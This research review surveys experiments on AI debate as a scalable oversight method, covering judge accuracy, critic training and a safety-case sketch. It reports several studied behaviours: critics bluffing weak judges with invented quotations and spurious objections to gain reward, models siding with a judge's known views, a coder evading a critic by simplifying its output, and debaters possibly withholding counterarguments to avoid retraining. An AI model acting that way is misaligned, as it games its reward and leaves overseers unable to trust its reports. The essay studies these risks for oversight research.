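In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories from the collection that Parrish and colleagues and Michael and colleagues had used with human debaters. Only the debaters could read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without any help and 88% of the time after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. Judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

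Dishonest debaters still won 12% of the debates judged by people and 24% of those judged by models. When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, so the added skill helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Some tasks again used a text hidden from the judge, while in others, including mathematics, programming and logic, the judge could see the whole problem. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned consultants a side at random.

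Debate did less well when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared it with a judge answering the question alone. It helped when the text was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them. The researchers suggested that models trained to answer questions directly may be poorly prepared to judge debates.

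Neither study separates the effect of refutation from the effect of the evidence that the honest debater supplies. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

### What a hidden text does and does not imitate

Irving and colleagues proposed hiding information from the judge because few AI systems in 2018 were more capable than people. The debaters' extra knowledge would substitute for better reasoning. This setup is a good imitation of cases where the judge could understand the evidence but has no time to read it all. In a dispute over a huge archive, for example, debaters could reveal the few passages that matter.

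Hiding a story from the judge is a poorer imitation of cases where the judge has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning. If two debaters disagree about who stole a ring in the hidden story, one genuine quotation may settle the question. In a disagreement about a difficult proof, the judge already has every line, so quoting one adds nothing. The honest debater has to explain why the line is wrong, and the judge has to understand the explanation.

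Debates about a story hidden from the judge may also make refutations too easy to find. Both debaters can search the story, which is a few thousand words long, so a liar has little chance to hide a flaw in an obfuscated argument. But hiding the text also makes the honest debater's task harder, because the judge cannot read the rest of a passage to check whether an objection is fair.

Other researchers give the judge the full problem and use a stronger model as the debater. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles by itself, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5%. Both are Google models, though. Kenton and colleagues, who also had a weaker Google model judge a stronger one, point out that such models have similar designs and training. People judging a far more capable AI system may make different mistakes than these model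 judges do.

### Evidence about disputed claims

Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 fall between these two approaches. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. The human judges could read the claim itself and usually had an opinion about it. The debates raised the judges' accuracy by about 7 points.

To see how the debaters persuaded people, Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the strategies in each transcript. The table gives the share of claims for which both models detected a strategy.

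| Strategy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting conflicting evidence | 67% | 43–56% |
| Offering an alternative explanation | 23–27% | 25–35% |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 7–8% | 0–3% |

Debaters presented conflicting evidence more often than consultants did, as one would expect if they were answering each other. But they rarely showed that an opponent's reasoning failed. Conflicting evidence can refute a claim, but it may also just support the other answer, and the labels do not distinguish the two. The debates may therefore have contained little close criticism of arguments.

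Judges were also more realistic about their own accuracy after a debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that after consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with model judges. Some were copies of GPT-4o told to take on the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs.

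| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge, with a margin of 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B. In three of these comparisons GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so the debaters' advantage over the judge came from their sources, not from greater ability.

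### Arguing against one's own beliefs

These experiments assigned debaters a side, so a "dishonest" debater might have been defending an answer it would have given anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore first measured what the debaters believed. They asked four language models 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. They treated each model's most common answer as its belief, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question. The models then argued both for and against their own answers, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

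All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is the judge's own prior beliefs. On any given question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues think these beliefs played a substantial part. If models from different companies tend to agree on moral questions, a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. The questions also had no established right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether true answers beat false ones. It compares sincere with insincere argument, and either kind can support or refute a claim.

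In a separate test, GPT-5 compared single arguments that each debating model had made for and against its own view, without knowing which view the model held. It usually rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. Even so, the models won less often when they argued against their beliefs.

Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when the researchers did not describe the judge. In the original debate game, where debaters choose their own answers, a debater could likewise win by agreeing with a judge's prejudice and leaving the opponent to refute it.

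### Judges with false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate can overcome a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, writing at the same time in three rounds of at most 100 words each. Human judges improved from 41% to 58% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy (51% before and 49% after).

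The researchers also told model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before and after.

| Belief given to the judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate helped judges keep true beliefs, but it seems to have helped them keep false ones too. Although every debate included an argument for the correct statement, judges who started with a false belief also heard an argument for that belief, and they ended up slightly less accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, too, having an opponent did more to preserve right answers than to correct wrong ones.

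Other judges responded differently. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. Some of this may reflect how each model interpreted its instructions, which were to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

Accuracy fell most for Gemma-3-4B, a small judge to which the researchers had given no belief. It chose the right statement 72% of the time before the debates and 48% afterwards, even though an honest debater had three turns to defend the truth in each debate. This shows that a true answer can lose its advantage when two skilled debaters argue before a weak judge. It does not show that the false arguments were more persuasive than the true ones, because a judge who cannot follow a debate and picks a side at random would also be right about half the time.

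The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Larger models probably knew many of the correct statements from training, so they had little to gain from debate unless the researchers had given them a false belief.

In another part of the study, panels of model judges discussed the debates before giving a final verdict. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The researchers say this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it is weak evidence because the judges were mostly following the majority. When the panels included different models with different personas, judges who were alone in being wrong changed their minds more often than judges who were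 alone in being right (25.8% against 18.7%).

### Objections the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of criticism, because their critic only agrees or disagrees with a given program or puzzle solution. A critic who disagrees can give the judge an objection to check, such as an input on which the program fails or one of the puzzle's examples that the proposed rule does not fit.

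The table compares the five pairings. The gain is measured in macro-F1, the average of two scores that each combine precision and recall, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself, with the consultancy figure before the debate figure.

| Critic and judge | Solved alone (critic, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself |
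|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

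In the last two pairings, judges checked less when a critic was present, and the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the two problems occurred together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether extra support could replace criticism by giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one on the programming problems. For the larger Qwen pairing, where debate had helped, the judge still did worse with two consultants than with debate. This is some of the best evidence that an opponent does more than add argument, although the researchers describe the test as preliminary and did not run it on the logic puzzles.

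The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, especially on the puzzles, and less often by raising false objections. This pattern may not hold in debates where one side must always attack.

### Whether replies help

In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they saw the debaters' replies. Replies could let an honest debater expose a false objection, but these judges already checked the critic's objection themselves, and most of the objections were sound, so there was little for a reply to correct.

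Letting the solver reply to the critic made more difference in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where the critic earned more reward the more often the judge rejected a solution. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, these replies had no advantage. The researchers then turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this weaker judge, verdicts matched the solutions' actual correctness best when the solver could reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critique or reply.

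In the transcripts, the critic often bluffed when facing the weakened judge, which may explain this result. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Letting the solver reply therefore seems most useful when the judge cannot tell a false objection from a true one without help.

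Letting debaters reply also gives one of them the last word. Carro and colleagues compared debates in which both models wrote at the same time with ones in which they took turns. In the turn-taking debates, each model spoke three times, so the second speaker could answer all three of its opponent's statements and the first speaker only two. The second speaker won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six pairings. As in the digit experiment, this advantage does not depend on the speaker being right.

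Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge probably did not improve because the solver had the last word. That alone would have helped the solver defend wrong solutions as well as right ones, without making the judge better at telling them apart. But the solver's replies were not careful refutations either. They used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, and Kenton and colleagues say this was not the behavior they had hoped for.

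## Whether training teaches debaters to refute and keeps the skill

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments bluffed because it worked. Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, which may be a sound refutation, a false objection or more evidence for the debater's own side. Even a debater that learns to expose lies might lose the skill once its opponents stop lying.

### The forgetting cycle

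Irving and colleagues hoped that training would settle near an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest, but they also described how it might cycle instead.

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and learn to point out flaws along the way.
2. Once they are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least how to point out lies.
3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

If 1% of 10,000 training debates contain a lie, only 100 debates give debaters practice at refuting one. The other 9,900 reward different skills, such as explaining a true answer clearly, and learning those may overwrite the model's ability to expose lies.

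Training will reward lying again if debaters' skill at refutation declines far enough. Two equally able honest debaters each win half of their debates. If an honest debater exposes 80% of lies, a liar wins only 20% of the time and would do better to tell the truth. If the honest debater exposes only 40%, a liar wins 60% of the time, so training favors lying and lies become more common. Once lies appear in 20% of debates, debaters practise refuting them in 2,000 of every 10,000 debates, and the skill may recover. The decline could therefore correct itself, but developers who stopped training before the skill recovered could release a model that had just learned to lie.

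Even if every answer were true, debaters would still get some practice at refuting, because one debater can raise false objections that the other has to refute. But defending a familiar answer is a different task from finding a flaw hidden in someone else's.

### Past opponents and assigned lies

One remedy is to keep earlier versions of the model and have the current version debate them too. Irving and colleagues say that such a pool sometimes prevents bad cycles but is not always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained against a pool, but later versions did not.

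Another remedy is to assign one debater a false answer. The table shows how much practice each design would provide if debaters who choose their own answers lie in 1% of debates and the past opponents lie in half of theirs. These numbers are illustrative.

| Design | Debates with a lie, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Debaters choose their own answers | 100 |
| A past opponent takes part in 10% of debates | 590 |
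| One side must defend a false answer in 10% of debates | 1,090 |
| One side must defend a false answer in every debate | 10,000 |

A pool preserves old lies, so a debater may stay good at refuting those but be unable to refute a new one. Experiments with critics that do not learn during training suggest a similar weakness. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, solvers trained against a fixed critic did no better than solvers trained with no critic. *RLAC* (2025) reports a milder problem in programming. A fixed critic's test cases became minor variations of earlier ones, and the model writing the programs learned to avoid detection by simplifying its output instead of fixing its bugs. That model solved 92.1% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.3% when the critic kept learning. A pool that developers regularly refresh would have less of this problem than a single fixed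 critic.

Assigned lies give much more practice, but they also train a model to argue for things it may know to be false. Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that their original game does not explicitly train anyone to deceive. Developers could reduce this problem by using a separate model to lie and never releasing it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes two precedents: a "sneaky" model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to write convincing wrong solutions, and bugs McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert.

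A liar that keeps learning can also make the refuter's practice harder over time. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model learned to insert errors into solutions while another learned to catch them. On a problem about rolling a die, the first model miscounted the odd faces early in training. Midway through, it misread the rules in a way that looked consistent, and later it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. It seems to have struggled to produce errors about when a theorem applies, so the second model presumably got little practice catching them.

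Telling a model to lie is not enough to keep it lying if the reward favors the truth. Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong final answers but still rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned its instructions in the solution. Late in training it ignored them, solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver without them. This is encouraging for debate, but developers who want a model to keep lying have to fix the false answer in advance or reward the model for defending it.

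### What self-play changed in debaters' arguments

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael assigned one of the two debaters a false answer in every debate they ran for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The questions were again about stories the judge could not read. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier project that also used self-play, but according to Arnesen and colleagues, the project did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

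They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, as follows.

1. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4.
2. It then debated a copy of itself for two turns. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. The judge stated its confidence in the model's side at the end of every branch. A speech's score was the average confidence over the branches that followed from it.
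4. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech of each pair, with more weight on pairs whose scores were far apart.

The researchers collected 7,512 pairs of speeches this way, trained on them, and then repeated the process with the improved model.

The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier studies. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were defending the right answer. A judge that agrees so easily would have understated how well consultancy can work. The researchers did not train the judge on their own model's debates.

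Training raised the debater's win rate from 31% to 67% in a tournament among versions saved at different points in training. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the debater was rewarded only for winning. Consultants became more persuasive with training too, but the judge did not become more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues used three kinds of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over versions of each model from different stages of training.

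| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The two sides could read and answer each other's arguments only in the debates. Adding a second consultant and then judging the two together accounts for 7 of the 9 points between the first row and the last. Refutation may explain the remaining points, about 2, but so may training, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. One-turn debates, where nobody could reply, had been just as useful to the judge.

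The clearest change in the debaters' arguments was that their speeches contained 96% more quoted words by the end of training. Consultants quoted about 70% less, though this trend was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in a second speech repeated the first. The debaters' new habits also worked on a judge they had not trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Their win rates under it correlated at 0.98 with those under the usual judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

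The debaters wrote what looked like refutations. In one debate about why a family in a story is travelling, both sides opened their second speech by claiming the other had misinterpreted a character's words. Because the honest and dishonest debaters made this objection in almost the same terms, the judge could learn little from it. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. Their debaters were small models with one chance to reply, so more capable models might refute better. But this experiment shows that training can improve a judge's accuracy without teaching debaters to refute.

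### Critics that learn to object

A critic that only attacks an answer cannot win by supporting its own. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to act as both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. At their best, solvers trained this way answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.6% for solvers trained without a critic and 77.3% for solvers rewarded directly for correct answers.

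To see when each role stopped improving, the researchers had solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training compete against each other. Later critics did better than earlier ones against the same solver until about 25% of the way through training. Solvers improved until about 40%. After that, win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear sign of cycling.

This is the best available evidence against the forgetting cycle, but the cycle depends on lies becoming rare, and neither experiment shows what happens to refutation when they do. Roughly a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at peak accuracy, which would give the critic about 2,500 flawed solutions in every 10,000 debates. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters faced a false answer every time. Kenton and colleagues also compared only versions no more than 5% of training apart. A late critic could have forgotten how to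 expose early solvers' mistakes without losing to recent solvers, and only a match between a late critic and an early solver would reveal it.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but the critic could earn reward without a majority. If the judge would accept a correct solution in all eight votes, a critic that concedes earns nothing, while a false objection that changes one vote earns 0.125. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It behaved the same way whether it was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to argue as strongly as possible against every solution.

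Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a more serious version of this in a similar experiment. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Training can therefore improve answers while making the debates about them less trustworthy. This matters more if developers rely on the judge's verdicts than if they use only the answers.

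### Rewarding objections that are true

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict is safer than rewarding it for persuading a judge, but it can still reward invented flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a model that correctly gives a flawed proof a low score earns the full reward even if it made up the flaw it describes. The remedy was to train a second model to check whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score, and to include the second model's findings in the first model's reward.

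*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) takes a similar approach, rewarding a model based on how well its analysis of a proof agrees with an expert's. The trained model checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It scored 82.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall for proofs kept out of training, substantially higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of this advantage may come from the repeated checks rather than the training. In *RLAC*, the critic names one way an answer might fail, and an external validator tests whether it does.

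All three methods need a way to tell true objections from false ones, such as an expert's marking or a program that runs a test. Debate is meant for questions where developers have no such check. The methods could still help if critics that learn honest habits on checkable problems keep them on other problems, but these results do not show that they would.

A critic may also be able to recognize a wrong solution but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train two further critics on fixed solutions. One had to say whether each solution was correct, and it learned to do so accurately. The other, a model of the same kind, had to convince the usual judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The obstacle was therefore persuading the judge, and the researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

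### Whether models follow the human order

Children support their own claims before they reliably refute other people's, and teenagers often don't address an opponent's reasons unless asked to. Language models might show the same pattern for a different reason. Developers train them to give answers people like, and people tend to like agreement. The untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge, for example, sided with most consultants. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a consultant's defense of an answer made model judges more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right.

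Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded often at first and rarely later, but this change does not clearly match the teenagers' progress. About two-thirds of the early solutions were correct, so many of the early concessions were probably right. The critic stopped conceding because training did not reward it for conceding, and it then raised more false objections as well as more true ones as a result.

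The case against comparing models to teenagers is stronger. Much of the teenagers' difficulty was in realizing that they needed to answer the other side, and a model's role as critic already requires it to do that. Models also don't learn skills in the same order as children, who talk with family and friends for years before they meet a formal argument. A model's training text mixes essays, proofs, reviews and quarrels together.

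An assigned role removes the choice of whether to refute only if the role is to attack. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters were each assigned a side, which they could defend by refuting the opponent or by quoting more of the story. The clearest effect of training was that they quoted more. The competitive debaters in Michael and colleagues' study also had assigned sides, and they still answered each other only moderately well. In this respect, debaters with a side to defend resemble the teenagers more than critics do.

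There seems to be no direct evidence on the order in which models acquire the two skills. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped improving before their solver did, but this shows when each role levelled off in one late stage of training, not when the model first became able to do either task. The further critic learned to classify solutions, which suggests that the original one levelled off before reaching the limit of its ability. Comparisons of critique quality across model sizes don't settle the order either, because a larger model is not a later stage of a smaller one. A proper test would save copies of one model throughout its training and have each copy solve a set of problems and find the flaws in a fixed set of wrong solutions.

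### What a safety case would require of training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has learned honesty through debate. They consider the danger that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

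Their argument has four parts: training has taught the debaters to play close to the best possible strategies, those strategies are mostly honest, the system stays that way after release, and the few remaining errors cannot cause a disaster. The table lists what this requires of training and the evidence so far.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the best strategies | Proofs for prover-estimator debate, if arguments are stable |
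| Training has reached a point where neither debater is still improving | Stable win rates in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment |
| No very different strategy would do much better | No direct test |
| The debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | No direct test |
| The judge has no large systematic errors | Mixed results with both human and model judges |
| Continued training keeps errors rare after release | No direct test |

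Buhl and colleagues call the fourth requirement an exploration guarantee. It is needed because a model might avoid certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them and changing its current behavior. Their example is a debater withholding a good counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. If both debaters are copies of the same model, both might withhold the same counterargument. In the transcripts this would look like forgetting, since in either case nobody refutes the lie.

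One test they propose is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, it was probably not holding back. Kenton and colleagues trained extra critics on fixed solutions, but they also changed what the critics were rewarded for, so the results do not show whether the original critic had missed a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee, and that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

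They suggest training an existing language model through prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, using a one-billion-parameter model and questions about long stories. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned to match those judgments, and the prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers. Guan and Hou report that the debaters fell into degenerate strategies, in which the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses or the debate stopped conveying anything useful.

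They argue that the small model was not the only problem, and that ordinary training may fail to find the honest strategies the theory describes. This may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. A more capable model might succeed, or might fail for different reasons.

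*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues' sketch partly does this, because the system's answers and actions are still debated after release and developers keep retraining it on the results. But if the earlier training has worked, lies should be rarest after release, so the debaters will get the least practice at refuting them then.
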